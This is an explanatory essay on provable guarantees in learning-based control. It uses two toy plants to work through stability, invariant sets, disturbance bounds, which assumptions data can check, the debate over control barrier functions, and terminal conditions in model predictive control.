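# Provable guarantees and heuristics in learning-based control: which assumptions can be checked

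## What a control guarantee claims and what it depends on

Control engineering is the practice of making physical systems behave as intended. For example, a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature, and an autopilot holds an aircraft on its heading. Engineers call the physical system the plant. A controller reads sensors on the plant, computes a command and sends it to an actuator such as a valve or a motor. The sensors then measure the plant's response, and the cycle repeats. The plant and controller form a closed loop, acting on each other through measurement and feedback.

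In learning-based control, part of the design comes from recorded data. Engineers may use the data to learn a model, which predicts the plant's next state from its current state and the command. They may also use the data to learn a policy, the machine-learning term for a controller, which maps the state directly to a command. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial written for the tenth year of a series of conference sessions on the subject, counts 182 papers in that series alone.

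A controller built this way can do well in every trial and still fail in a situation nobody tried. Control theorists therefore try to prove that the closed loop has some property, such as staying below a speed limit, in every situation of a stated kind. A guarantee is a proved statement of this sort, and it holds if certain assumptions about the plant, the data, the sensors or the surroundings are true.

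### Two small plants

Most of the literature writes the plant as a rule that turns the present state into the next one:

xₖ₊₁ = f(xₖ, uₖ, wₖ)

Here k counts time steps, x is the state (for a car, position and speed), u is the command, and w is the disturbance, meaning every influence the controller does not set. A controller is a function u = π(x). Nobody knows f exactly. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) splits f into a part that engineers know beforehand, usually from physics, and an unknown part that must be learned from data.

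Two plants whose state is a single number are enough to show most of the difficulties. Write x⁺ for the next state.

Plant A: x⁺ = 0.5x + w

Plant B: x⁺ = 1.5x + u + w, with u = −x, limited to ±1

In both plants, x is the deviation from a desired value, and the requirement is |x| ≤ 1 at all times. The proof allows for any disturbance w with |w| ≤ w̄, where w̄ is called the disturbance bound. Without a disturbance, plant A's deviation halves at every step, while plant B's grows by half unless feedback counteracts it. As long as |x| ≤ 1, the actuator can deliver the command −x in full, and substituting it gives x⁺ = 1.5x − x + w = 0.5x + w, which is plant A's equation. When |x| > 1, the actuator is at its limit and plant B no longer follows this equation.

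### Stability

An equilibrium is a state x̄ that the closed loop never leaves if it starts there and no disturbance acts. For plants A and B it is x̄ = 0. The equilibrium is asymptotically stable if, for every start close enough to it,

‖xₖ − x̄‖ ≤ β(‖x₀ − x̄‖, k),

where β grows with the initial distance and shrinks to zero as k increases. In plain words, a loop that starts near the equilibrium stays near it and ends up there. Plant A satisfies this with |xₖ| = 0.5ᵏ|x₀|.

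For a nonlinear plant one can rarely write the trajectories down like that. The usual way round the problem is a Lyapunov function V, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the equilibrium, positive elsewhere, and decreasing at every step:

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −α(‖x − x̄‖),

with α zero at zero and increasing from there. A pendulum with friction loses energy on every swing and must come to rest, and nobody needs to compute its path to know that. The inequality also involves only one step at a time, so a proof can go through the states instead of through infinitely long trajectories. On plant A, V(x) = |x| works, because without a disturbance it drops by 0.5|x| at each step.

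Disturbances spoil exact convergence. The corresponding notion is input-to-state stability, which adds a second term for the largest disturbance so far:

‖xₖ − x̄‖ ≤ β(‖x₀ − x̄‖, k) + γ(sup‖w‖)

The effect of the initial state fades, leaving a term that depends on the disturbance. For plant A the bound is |xₖ| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x₀| + 2w̄. With w̄ = 5 the plant is still stable in this sense, but its state may be as large as 10 in magnitude. A stability proof alone therefore does little to show that the state stays within the limit |x| ≤ 1.

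### Constraint satisfaction and invariant sets

Constraint satisfaction means that states and commands stay within set limits at all times. Formally, g(xₖ, uₖ) ≤ 0 for every time step k, which for the two plants is |xₖ| − 1 ≤ 0. Brunke and colleagues distinguish three strengths of constraint. A hard constraint always holds, and a probabilistic constraint holds with at least a stated probability p. A soft constraint penalizes violations but does not prevent them.

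Meeting the constraint now is no assurance of meeting it later. A car at full speed one metre from a wall has not hit the wall, and no braking will save it. What a proof of safety needs is an invariant set, a set S of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside:

if x ∈ S and |w| ≤ w̄, then x⁺ ∈ S

If every state in S leads to another state in S after one step, a system that starts in S never leaves it. If S also lies within the limits, the system always satisfies the constraint.

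Take S to be the set |x| ≤ 1. Inside it both plants follow x⁺ = 0.5x + w, so

|x⁺| ≤ 0.5|x| + |w| ≤ 0.5 + w̄.

If w̄ is at most 0.5, the right-hand side is at most 1, so the set is invariant. If w̄ is larger than 0.5, the state x = 1 and the disturbance w = w̄ give x⁺ = 0.5 + w̄ > 1, so the set is not invariant. For both plants, then, |x| ≤ 1 is invariant exactly when w̄ ≤ 0.5.

### From the model to the plant

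Anyone can check that arithmetic, but the value of w̄ is a claim about the world, covering gusts, friction and everything else the equation leaves out. Suppose a learned model gives plant B's coefficient as 1.5 and the true value is 1.6. The model's equation still describes the plant if w absorbs the missing 0.1x. For |x| ≤ 1, this uses up as much as 0.1 of the 0.5 available, leaving 0.4 for the gusts. A sensor that misreads x by up to 0.1 uses up another 0.1. Schoellig and colleagues describe the same method for linear plants with many states, where the errors in the learned coefficients are multiplied by the largest permitted states and commands, then combined with the outside disturbance in one enlarged set.

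The guarantee is then only as strong as the bound on the model error. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point for neural Lyapunov functions, where a hard error bound gives a deterministic guarantee and a high-probability bound gives one that holds with high probability.

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, turn this dependence into a formula. With their symbols slightly simplified, it is

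(model ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ A ⇒ (plant ⊨ G),

where ⊨ means "satisfies". Ĝ is a property that someone has proved of the model, G is the matching property of the real system in its real environment, and A is the assumption that links the two. For plant B, Ĝ is the invariance of |x| ≤ 1 under disturbances up to 0.5. G is the fact one wants, that the real deviation stays within 1. A has to cover the whole distance between them: the real plant follows the equation with some |w| ≤ 0.5 at every step, it starts inside the set, and the actuator delivers what the controller commands.

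If A is false, the guarantee no longer applies, but the plant may well stay within its limits. A disturbance of 0.6 breaks the assumption, but it pushes the state over the upper limit only if x is already above 0.8. A plant can therefore run for a long time without any visible sign that the assumption is false.

Conditions are also easy to overlook. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, begins with the seemingly obvious statement that a bouncing ball that starts at height H stays between the ground and H. As a logical formula, this is false, because a ball thrown upwards from H rises above H. The version that Platzer calls valid adds that the initial speed is zero, that gravity pulls downwards, and that the ball leaves each bounce at exactly the speed at which it arrived. The last assumption is stricter than necessary, to keep the formulas short,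 so even a list of assumptions that makes a statement valid can be longer or stricter than the plant requires.

### Four kinds of assumption

Li and colleagues count something as an assumption only if it could turn out to be either true or false, so they excluded phrases such as "we assume the environment behaves reasonably" when they collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers. That filter is sensible, but it admits assumptions that could be refuted and never confirmed. For someone deciding whether to rely on a guarantee, it is more useful to sort assumptions by what it would take to confirm them. A calculation can settle some assumptions, and a test on the plant can support others to a stated confidence. Some need monitoring while the system runs, and some cannot be confirmed by any finite set of measurements.

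A good example of an assumption that a calculation settles is the rank condition in direct data-driven control, where engineers compute the feedback from recorded data without building a model first. For a linear plant with noise-free data, Schoellig and colleagues give a recipe that yields a stabilising controller if

rank [U; X] = nᵤ + nₓ.

U and X are the recorded commands and states, stacked in one matrix, and the right-hand side is the number of command signals plus the number of state variables. The condition ensures that commands and states varied independently, so their effects can be told apart. For plant B the required rank is 2. Data from a run under the feedback u = −x fail because every command is the negative of the state, so the rank is 1. Two samples suffice if one has x = 0 and u = 0.5 and the other has x = 0.5 and u = 0. *Safe Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Dynamics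 and Control* (Drgoňa, Nghiem and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar check for a learned linear model, which is stable if all its eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks the state along its natural directions, are smaller than 1 in size. The rank calculation tests the data and the eigenvalue calculation tests the model, but neither tests the separate assumption that the plant is linear.

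The claim that plant A's disturbance exceeds 0.5 in fewer than one step in a hundred can be tested on the plant. If the true share were one in a hundred or more, a run of 300 independent steps without a single exceedance would occur less than 5% of the time, so a clean run supports the claim with 95% confidence. Statistical tests can also detect violations of the "no distribution shift" assumption, which Li and colleagues use as an example. It holds that observations in operation follow the same distribution as the data behind the model. *Nonlinear System Identification* (2019), a roadmap for users, recommends testing the error bounds themselves. The engineer excites the plant several times with different signals, fits the same model to each recording, and compares the actual scatter of the results with the theoretical prediction. When the model has the wrong structure, the predicted scatter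 is too small. The roadmap also warns that the tests must cover the full domain of interest, which is harder than specifying that domain.

Other assumptions can be checked during operation. On plant A, the controller can compute x⁺ − 0.5x after each step to recover the disturbance that has just acted, and any value above 0.5 shows that the assumption has failed. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) develops monitors that similarly compare successive measurements with what the model permits. They build on ModelPlex, a method that automatically derives the monitoring conditions from the model and proves them correct. A monitor can stop a wrong command before it reaches the actuator, but it can detect a gust only after the plant has moved.

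That leaves the assumptions which no finite data can confirm, and some of the most widely used error bounds in learning-based control rest on one. Kernel methods, a family of techniques for learning functions from samples, come with bounds of the form

|f(x) − s(x)| ≤ P(x) · ‖f‖,

where f is the unknown function, s is the approximation learned from noise-free samples, and P(x) is a computable factor that is zero at the data points. The quantity ‖f‖ is the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) norm, roughly a measure of how rough the function is. To use the bound one needs an upper limit on ‖f‖. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, explain why the data do not supply it. The approximation s is the function of smallest norm that passes through all the samples. The true function passes through them too and may do anything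 in between, so ‖s‖ ≤ ‖f‖ always. More samples can raise this floor, but no number of them provides a ceiling.

*Inverse Learning-Based Output Feedback Control of Nonlinear Systems with Verifiable Guarantees* (2026) calls finding a reliable upper bound on ‖f‖ that is not too conservative an open problem, and notes that related work often assumes such a bound is available. It mentions multiplying ‖s‖ by a safety factor as a practical option. Wenzel and colleagues say that heuristics for this norm invalidate all the safety guarantees built on them. Their own method extrapolates from the rate at which ‖s‖ levels off as the samples get denser. It needs noise-free samples and a function somewhat smoother than the norm itself requires. This extra smoothness may well be easier to believe of a given plant than a number for ‖f‖, but finite data do not confirm it either.

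Data can likewise show that the bound w̄ is too small but not that it is large enough, since a future disturbance may exceed the largest one recorded. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) states a similar limit for its own test, which can show that a measured trajectory does not fit a model but cannot validate the model. Design methods usually take the bound as given. In *Controller design for robust invariance from noisy data* (2020), for instance, the task is to find a feedback that keeps a given set invariant for every linear plant compatible with the recorded data and the disturbance bound. The bound therefore determines both which plants count as compatible and which disturbances the controller must withstand. If it is too small, the true plant may not be among the compatible plants.

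The wording of an assumption can change whether and how it can be checked. "The disturbance never exceeds 0.5" cannot be confirmed. "It exceeds 0.5 in fewer than one step in a hundred" can be tested, and "it has not exceeded 0.5 so far" can be checked with just a monitor. But the invariance proof for plants A and B uses the first wording, and the weaker ones support only weaker conclusions.

### What the main families of methods assume

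The table condenses an overview by Schoellig and colleagues. It refers to Gaussian processes, which are learned models that give an uncertainty range with each prediction. Model predictive control (MPC) repeatedly uses a model's predictions to optimise a short sequence of actions, then applies only the first. Reinforcement learning (RL) finds a policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

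| Method family | Main things taken as given | Guarantees listed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression model | Linear structure, at least locally, or a chosen set of basis functions | Robust stability; robust or probabilistic constraint satisfaction |
| Neural-network model | Network architecture; optionally physical structure or limits on how fast outputs change | Stability, if such limits hold; input-to-state stability for recurrent networks |
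| Gaussian process model | Prior mean, kernel and noise model | Probabilistic constraint satisfaction; stability through robust invariant sets; worst-case safety from confidence regions |
| Feedback computed directly from data | Linear plant, or known basis functions; rank condition | Stability, also robust; computable regions of attraction |
| Data-driven predictive control | Rank condition; long enough horizon; suitable tuning | Stability and robustness; constraint satisfaction |
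| Model-free RL | Reward function, definition of states and actions | "none intrinsic" |
| Model-based RL | As for model-free RL, optionally some model structure | Safety through Lyapunov functions, barrier functions or safety filters; soft constraints |
| Imitation learning and approximate MPC | An expert to copy, human or MPC | Constraint satisfaction despite copying errors, through margins or projection |
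| Tuning by Bayesian optimisation | Controller structure; Gaussian process prior on performance | Whatever the controller structure provides; safe tuning |

Model-free RL gets this entry because it builds no model of the plant and, according to a neighbouring column in the tutorial, does not explicitly model its estimation errors. A policy trained this way on plant B might turn out to be u = −x, and the invariance proof would then apply to it unchanged. But the engineer would have to supply both the proof and the value of w̄. The word "intrinsic" allows for such additions, including a safety filter, which is a separate component that changes commands that would take the plant out of a safe set.

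A guarantee in the right-hand column is only as reliable as the assumptions in the middle column. The tutorial demonstrates this with a car on unknown terrain whose true profile is a cosine wave, sampled with noise and with a gap in the data. Bayesian linear regression, which fits weights to a chosen set of basis functions and estimates its own uncertainty, predicted the profile reliably even across the gap when the basis functions were periodic and matched the terrain. The tutorial then repeats the exercise with incorrect structure. This mistake can bias the prediction and make it overconfident, so that the error doesn't show in the uncertainty band.

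## Whether a theorem with an unchecked assumption is worth having

A theorem about a controller has the form "if A holds, the closed loop has property G". For many learned controllers nobody can establish A, and control researchers disagree about what the theorem is then worth. They are often arguing about different questions: whether the theorem is true, whether it applies to a particular plant, and whether it is useful for design. A referee can check the proof without examining the plant, but the theorem applies only if A holds for that plant. Even if it does not apply, it may help an engineer design a better controller.

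A proof about a model carries over to the plant only if A holds, as the formula from Li and colleagues makes explicit. Neither side can dispute this, because it is a point of logic.

### What the critics object to

The easiest way to prove a safety theorem is to assume safety. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (Kim, 2026) gives a deliberately empty example: if some controller keeps the state inside a safe set, then the state stays inside that set under that controller. This theorem is true but useless, and Kim argues that published work on control barrier functions often has the same structure.

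A control barrier function (CBF) is a function h of the state that is zero or positive exactly on the set in which the state should stay. At every state in that set, the actuator must be able to deliver a command for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is zero at zero and increases from there. (Kim works in continuous time, so a rate of change takes the place of the difference between two steps.) Well inside the set, h may fall quickly. At the edge, where h = 0, it may not fall at all, so the state cannot cross. The theorem is correct, given some smoothness conditions, if such a command exists everywhere in the set. In robotics, though, people tend to pick h from geometry, for instance the distance to an obstacle, and invoke the theorem without checking what the real actuator can do. Kim calls an unchecked h of this kind a candidate. Treating it as a valid CBF amounts to assuming that a safe controller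 exists, which is the empty example again.

Kim's counterexample is a vehicle on a line, with a wall at position 0 and an acceleration of at most 1. It starts at the wall, moving towards it at the speed of light. Anyone who assumes that a safe controller exists can "prove" this vehicle safe. In fact, a vehicle at distance p that approaches at speed v can avoid the wall only if

p ≥ v²/(2a),

where a is the strongest braking available. At 5 m/s, with brakes that manage 5 m/s², that comes to 2.5 m. The size of the safe set therefore depends on the brakes.

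Another complaint is that theorems include conditions because the proof needs them, whether or not anyone knows that they hold. *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (2025) makes the trade-off between assumptions and guarantees unusually explicit. It presents three ways to learn a control barrier function (CBF) that takes both the state and the command as arguments. The first uses ordinary reinforcement learning and makes no assumptions, but its learning error could in principle grow without limit, so it has no guarantee. The second requires a known safe control policy, and the third requires a valid CBF. These assumptions make it possible to bound the errors and prove safety. The third method still adds something for an engineer who has a valid CBF, because the learned function can be used to judge a command without the plant's equations,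 which an ordinary CBF needs. But finding a valid CBF is the hard part, and the theorem assumes that it has already been done.

Such complaints also come from people who write proofs themselves. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) object to a controller-tuning method whose proof needs a number that engineers currently cannot derive from what they know. They replace that requirement with an assumption that is easier to interpret. The argument is older in model predictive control, where David Mayne defended the terminal conditions that designers add to obtain a stability proof.

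Kim shows that an experiment can seem to confirm a theorem without testing it, which can mislead readers and users. In simulations with ten round obstacles in a 10 m by 10 m area, a naive controller only had to keep the robot's predicted position clear of obstacles one or two time steps ahead, with steps of 0.01 s. On a robot whose velocity the controller sets directly, there were no collisions in 100 trials. On a robot with inertia, whose acceleration is limited to 5 m/s², the same approach led to collisions in 87% to 93% of trials, depending on the speed limit. At 5 m/s, this robot needs 2.5 m to stop but travels only 10 cm in two time steps.

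The first robot stands still when it receives no command, so almost any reasonable rule keeps it safe. Kim calls such plants passively safe. Plant A is similar because it returns to zero without a controller when there is no disturbance. When a paper states its theorem for general plants but runs its trials on a passively safe one, successful trials give readers confidence for reasons unrelated to the theorem.

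Recht (2026) makes a more sweeping criticism in *At least it's an ethos?*, a post accompanying his graduate seminar. He says that optimal control, which chooses commands by minimising a stated cost, gives engineers "a false sense of interpretability and rigor". Part of his argument is that nobody can solve the optimisation exactly beyond small or linear problems, so engineers approximate it and never know whether they have solved the original problem. A theorem about the exact optimum then does not cover the controller that runs on the plant. In his view, real robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of work in simulation and pilot programmes.

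Kim and Recht would fix the problem in opposite ways. Kim wants more proof, with researchers constructing or verifying the invariant sets they now assume, and has little faith in trials because a system that succeeds a million times can still fail on the next attempt. Kim is right that trials can't establish invariance, but a million independent trials without a failure do support a failure rate below about three in a million, with 95% confidence, as long as operation resembles the trials. A user may reasonably prefer that evidence to a theorem whose assumption nobody has checked.

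### What the defenders reply

Every guarantee about a physical system has conditions. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can only come from the assumptions and structure in how the problem is set up. A controller designed without a proof also depends on assumptions. If an engineer arrives at u = −x on plant B by trial and error, the loop still relies on |w| ≤ 0.5, but nobody has written that bound down.

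*The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) opens with Karl Åström's remark that "the cardinal sin in control is to believe that the plant is given". The paper contrasts this with the current advice to design controllers from data alone, without modelling. The criticism applies equally to a theorist who assumes that the plant satisfies some condition and never checks whether it does.

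Defenders also point to design errors that a proof would have prevented. Matni's talk *What do we know about learning and the Linear Quadratic Regulator?*, on joint work with Recht and others, opens with the line "Data-driven methods need guarantees". Its example is a server farm with three temperatures. Without control, each temperature's deviation grows by 1% per step and adds another 1% of its size to its neighbours' deviations. The designer has to estimate these coefficients from experiments. A naive design treats the estimates as exact, and in Matni's simulations it let the servers overheat about 10% of the time. When the true coefficient is 1.01, a slight underestimate can make an unstable plant look stable, and a controller based on that estimate may cool too little. A robust design has to stabilise every plant within a stated distance of the estimate, so it cannot make this mistake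 if the true plant is within that distance.

*Coarse-ID Control* (2018), a post on Recht's earlier blog, uses simulations to compare two ways of giving a robust design the distance between the estimated and the true model. One version used the actual distance, which is available only in a simulation. The other used an estimate from a bootstrap, a procedure that simulates fresh data sets and measures how much the fitted models scatter. The second version did slightly worse. An engineer could use only that version, so the theory was still useful with an error bound that had no guarantee behind it. The post also contains the best evidence for the other side, which is that naive design seems to work quite well in industry. The post calls it a great open problem to find reasonable assumptions that would explain why.

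The claim that proofs show what to measure has some mathematics behind it. To learn a linear plant's coefficients to within an error ε, Matni's analysis asks for a number of experiments N of about

N ≥ c · (s/r)² · (n + p) / (λ · ε²).

Here s is the size of the disturbance, and r is the size of the random test commands. The plant has n state variables and p command signals, and c contains constants and logarithmic factors. The number λ measures how strongly the commands move the plant in the direction they affect least. Halving the error takes four times as many experiments. Doubling the size of the test commands cuts the number of experiments needed to a quarter. If λ is tiny, adding an actuator may help more than collecting more data.

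An engineer can act on all of this without believing that the plant is exactly linear. But the engineer can't use the formula to calculate when to stop experimenting, because λ depends on the coefficients that the experiments are supposed to find. The companion bound on the controller's extra cost shrinks like 1/√N, but it contains a constant that also depends on those coefficients.

Recht would agree that measuring is valuable, since he reports in another post that every robotics student he has asked says that time spent identifying the plant improves the robot's performance enormously. The students presumably learned this from working on their robots, without a theorem to guide them.

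### What happens when the disturbance exceeds its bound

Defenders also argue that although assumptions are rarely exactly right, a guarantee usually degrades gradually, so a slightly wrong assumption does little harm. This claim can be tested numerically.

On plant A this is true, and one can prove it. Applying x⁺ = 0.5x + w repeatedly gives

x₁ = 0.5x₀ + w₀

x₂ = 0.25x₀ + 0.5w₀ + w₁

xₖ = 0.5ᵏx₀ + wₖ₋₁ + 0.5wₖ₋₂ + 0.25wₖ₋₃ + … + 0.5ᵏ⁻¹w₀

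The latest disturbance counts in full, the one before it counts half, and so on back to the start. If none of them is larger than w̄, together they contribute at most w̄(1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …), and the sum in brackets never exceeds 2. Therefore

|xₖ| ≤ 0.5ᵏ|x₀| + 2w̄,

and from a start at zero, |x| ≤ 2w̄ at all times.

This is the input-to-state stability bound from the previous section, with 2w̄ as the disturbance term γ. It holds for every w̄, so the theorem applies even if the disturbance isn't known in advance. If the disturbance is 20% larger than expected, the permanent part of the bound grows by 20%.

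A Lyapunov function can establish such a bound too. Schoellig and colleagues add a disturbance term to the earlier decrease condition:

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ −α(‖x − x̄‖) + σ(‖w‖),

where σ, like α, is zero at zero and increasing. The disturbance may push V up, but the further the state is from the equilibrium, the harder the first term pulls it down. With V = |x|, plant A satisfies |x⁺| − |x| ≤ −0.5|x| + |w|. So |x| must fall whenever it is larger than 2|w|, which leads back to the same limit of 2w̄.

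By the theorem from the previous section, the set |x| ≤ 1 is invariant for both plants if |w| ≤ 0.5. Suppose instead that the disturbance is a constant 0.6 and both plants start at x = 0.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.13 | 1.16 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.20 |
| Plant B | 0 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.18 | 1.36 | 1.64 | 2.07 | 5.07 |

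Plant A settles at 1.2, exactly the 2w̄ of the formula. It breaks the limit, but only by 0.2. Plant B follows the same path for three steps. At 1.05 the controller asks for a command of −1.05 and the actuator delivers −1, so from then on

x⁺ = 1.5x − 1 + 0.6 = 1.5x − 0.4.

Subtracting 0.8 from both sides gives x⁺ − 0.8 = 1.5(x − 0.8). The distance from 0.8 grows by half at every step, without limit.

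Plant B still diverges when the error is smaller. A constant disturbance of 0.51 carries the state past 1 on the sixth step, and the state then grows without bound, though more slowly than with the larger error. It is also not enough for the disturbance to return to a permitted value, because with x above 1 and w = 0.5, the next state is 1.5x − 0.5, which is larger than x.

How long the error lasts does matter. If the disturbance of 0.6 drops to zero after six steps, plant B is at 1.64 and recovers, passing through 1.47, 1.20 and 0.80. If it drops to zero one step later, the state is at 2.07, where the plant's growth of half of x per step exceeds the full command of −1, so the state never comes back.

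Plant B satisfies plant A's input-to-state stability inequality only while |x| ≤ 1. A disturbance of 0.6 makes plant B's state grow without bound, so no function γ can cover it. The theorem and the error in its assumption were the same for both plants, but plant A overshot slightly while plant B ran away. Anyone who relies on gradual degradation therefore has to establish it for their particular plant, including its actuator limits.

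Control theory has a famous case of its own, which Recht mentions in the same seminar post. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is the feedback that minimises a quadratic cost on a linear plant. When the controller knows the whole state, this feedback tolerates sizeable errors in the model. In 1978 John Doyle showed that no such tolerance is guaranteed when the controller has to estimate the state from noisy measurements, even with the best possible estimate. He wrote of guaranteed margins that "there are none". The optimal controller still stabilises the plant if the model is exact, but an arbitrarily small error in the model can be enough to destabilise it.

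### Whether a theorem helps when it does not apply

The failed proof for plant B still shows that the problem lies at the edge of the set, where the actuator is at its limit. At x = 1 the strongest possible command gives x⁺ = 1.5 − 1 + w, which stays within 1 only if w ≤ 0.5. One remedy is to react earlier, by replacing u = −x with u = −1.5x, still limited to ±1. As long as |x| is at most 2/3, this command cancels the plant's own motion and x⁺ = w. Under the constant disturbance of 0.6, the state goes to 0.6 and stays there, with a command of −0.9.

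The new controller also comes with a theorem that the set |x| ≤ 0.8 is invariant for disturbances up to 0.6. At the edge of the set, 1.5 · 0.8 − 1 + 0.6 is exactly 0.8. A constant disturbance of 0.7 would still make the state diverge.

An engineer could have found the better gain by trial and error, provided the tests included large enough disturbances. If the disturbances never exceeded 0.3, the state under u = −x would never exceed 0.6, the actuator would never reach its limit, and there would be no sign of the problem in the data.

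Kim's simulations contain a similar result, although Kim uses them to make a different point. On the robot with inertia, Kim also tried a form of CBF suited to such plants, with a setting that determines how fast the robot may approach an obstacle. Nobody had verified this CBF, so by Kim's definition it was a candidate. With the two most cautious settings there were no collisions at any speed limit, while the naive rule led to collisions in roughly nine in ten trials. With bolder settings the collision rate reached as much as 82%. The theorem guaranteed nothing in any of these runs, but it was still a guide to which quantity to restrict and which setting to turn down. Kim notes that zero collisions do not prove a setting valid.

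Even Recht describes optimal control as a useful scaffolding for design, because an engineer tuning several connected feedback loops would rather adjust two weighting matrices than a few dozen unrelated gains. Most robustness theorems do not cover nonlinear plants, but Recht argues elsewhere that if a weakness shows up in a simple linear example, engineers should not just hope that it is absent from a harder nonlinear one. Schoellig and colleagues suggest using stability and constraint satisfaction as regularisers, meaning preferences that steer training towards better-behaved controllers, much as a preference for simple functions steers other kinds of machine learning. That use does not require every assumption to hold. Theory is also not the only way to a good design, since reinforcement learning policies already fly racing drones and control four-legged walking robots without a stability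 proof.

A useful design aid can still mislead if its user takes it for a guarantee. Kim advises stating the safe set and the region of states the claim covers, showing that the actuator can deliver a suitable command throughout that region, and calling an unverified function a candidate. For plant B, that would mean writing "u = −x keeps |x| ≤ 1 from any start inside that range, if |w| never exceeds 0.5", and then saying what, if anything, has been done to check the 0.5 bound.

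## Conditions added so that the stability proof works

Some assumptions in a control theorem describe the plant, such as a bound on the gusts. Others are added because the proof fails without them, and the designer satisfies them by changing the controller. These added conditions are sufficient for stability, but the loop may be stable without them. The best-known set comes from model predictive control (MPC), whose theorists have argued for decades over whether to use them.

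At each step an MPC controller optimises a plan of N commands, where N is called the horizon, and applies only the first. The plan ignores everything after its last step, so the controller can fail to stabilise the plant even if every plan is optimal. For example, take plant B without a disturbance, x⁺ = 1.5x + u, and let the controller minimise the sum of x² + u² over the horizon. With N = 1 the sum includes only the present state, which the controller cannot change, and the command. The optimal command is therefore zero, and the state grows by half at every step.

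### Shifting the old plan

The standard remedy adds two things to the planning problem. A terminal cost F puts a price on the last predicted state, and a terminal set T is a region in which that state must lie. Inside T the designer also needs a local controller κ, which serves only in the proof and need never run. Köhler, Müller and Allgöwer (2023), in *Analysis and design of model predictive control frameworks for dynamic operation*, list what has to hold for every x in T:

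- the state x and the command κ(x) are within their limits;
- the next state under κ is again in T;
- F(next state) − F(x) ≤ −ℓ(x, κ(x)), where ℓ is the cost of one step.

The third condition means that the terminal cost must fall by at least the price of the step.

With N = 2, the controller plans commands u₀ and u₁, which lead from x₀ through x₁ to x₂ in T. It applies u₀, and if the model is exact, the plant arrives at x₁. The controller now needs a new plan, and the proof supplies one by dropping u₀ from the old plan and adding κ(x₂) at the end. The first two conditions make this plan permissible, so the problem stays solvable at every step, a property called recursive feasibility. The shifted plan costs

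old cost − ℓ(x₀, u₀) + [ℓ(x₂, κ(x₂)) + F(x₃) − F(x₂)],

and by the third condition the bracket is zero or negative. The controller may find something cheaper than the shifted plan but will never settle for anything dearer. The optimal cost V therefore falls by at least ℓ(x₀, u₀) at each step. With a technical condition that keeps V small near the equilibrium, this makes V a Lyapunov function. Longer horizons work the same way.

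On plant B, keep the actuator limit of ±1 and drop the requirement |x| ≤ 1 for now. Let T be the set |x| ≤ 1, with local law u = −x and terminal cost px². Under the local law the next state is 0.5x and the step costs x² + x² = 2x². The third condition becomes

0.25px² − px² ≤ −2x², so p ≥ 8/3.

The number 8/3 is the coefficient in the total cost of applying u = −x forever from state x, which is 2x² + 0.5x² + 0.125x² + … = (8/3)x². The terminal cost stands in for the cost after the planning horizon, and it must not be too small.

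From x = 0.8 with N = 2 and p = 8/3, the optimal commands are −0.87 and −0.36, with predicted states 0.33 and 0.135. The total cost is 1.684, of which the first step contributes 1.397. At 0.33, re-optimising lowers the cost from 0.2871 for the shifted plan to 0.2865. The improvement is tiny because u = −x is already close to optimal.

The terminal set also limits where the controller can start. The controller can reach |x| ≤ 1 in one step from |x| ≤ 1.33, in two steps from |x| ≤ 1.56, and in three steps from |x| ≤ 1.70. The limit approaches 2 as the horizon grows. Beyond 2, the actuator is too weak to bring the state back, with or without a terminal set.

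### What a failed condition means

Suppose the controller keeps its model and p = 8/3, but the plant's true coefficient is not 1.5.

| True coefficient | Third condition | Loop under u = −x | State after one MPC step from 0.8 | Optimal cost after that step (before: 1.684) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | holds | 0.5x, stable | 0.33 | 0.287 |
| 1.7 | fails | 0.7x, stable | 0.49 | 0.632 |
| 2.1 | fails | 1.1x, unstable | 0.81 | 1.726 |

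With a coefficient of 1.7, the terminal cost falls by only 1.36x² per step instead of the required 2x². Yet both the local loop and the loop with the MPC controller are stable, and the MPC controller's cost still drops by more than half. With 2.1, the same inequality fails and both loops are unstable. Failure of a sufficient condition is therefore no evidence of danger, and an engineer who knows only that the inequality failed cannot tell these two plants apart. Checking the eigenvalue of the local loop, which is the coefficient minus 1, does distinguish them, because u = −x stabilises the plant if this eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in size.

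The condition can fail because of the choice of p or of the local law. For 1.7, raising p to 4 satisfies the inequality, so the plant did not cause the failure. For 2.1, no value of p works with u = −x, but a stronger local law such as u = −2x would work on the smaller set |x| ≤ 0.5, where the actuator can deliver it.

Other proofs use different conditions. *Stability of Finite Horizon Optimisation based Control without Terminal Weight* (Chen, 2020) requires that the optimal cost of an auxiliary one-step problem can serve as a Lyapunov function under a suitable command. Chen and Yan (2023) extend this idea to MPC with a terminal cost and call their condition completely complementary to the existing ones.

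### Mayne's defence and his criticism

David Mayne, who helped put the shifting proof into its standard form, published a defence of terminal conditions in 2013. Its main result, as summarised in Mayne's *Robust and Stochastic MPC* (2015), is that a planning problem with hard limits on the state needs a terminal constraint, explicit or implicit, if it must stay solvable. The controller must be able to keep the state inside the set that this constraint defines.

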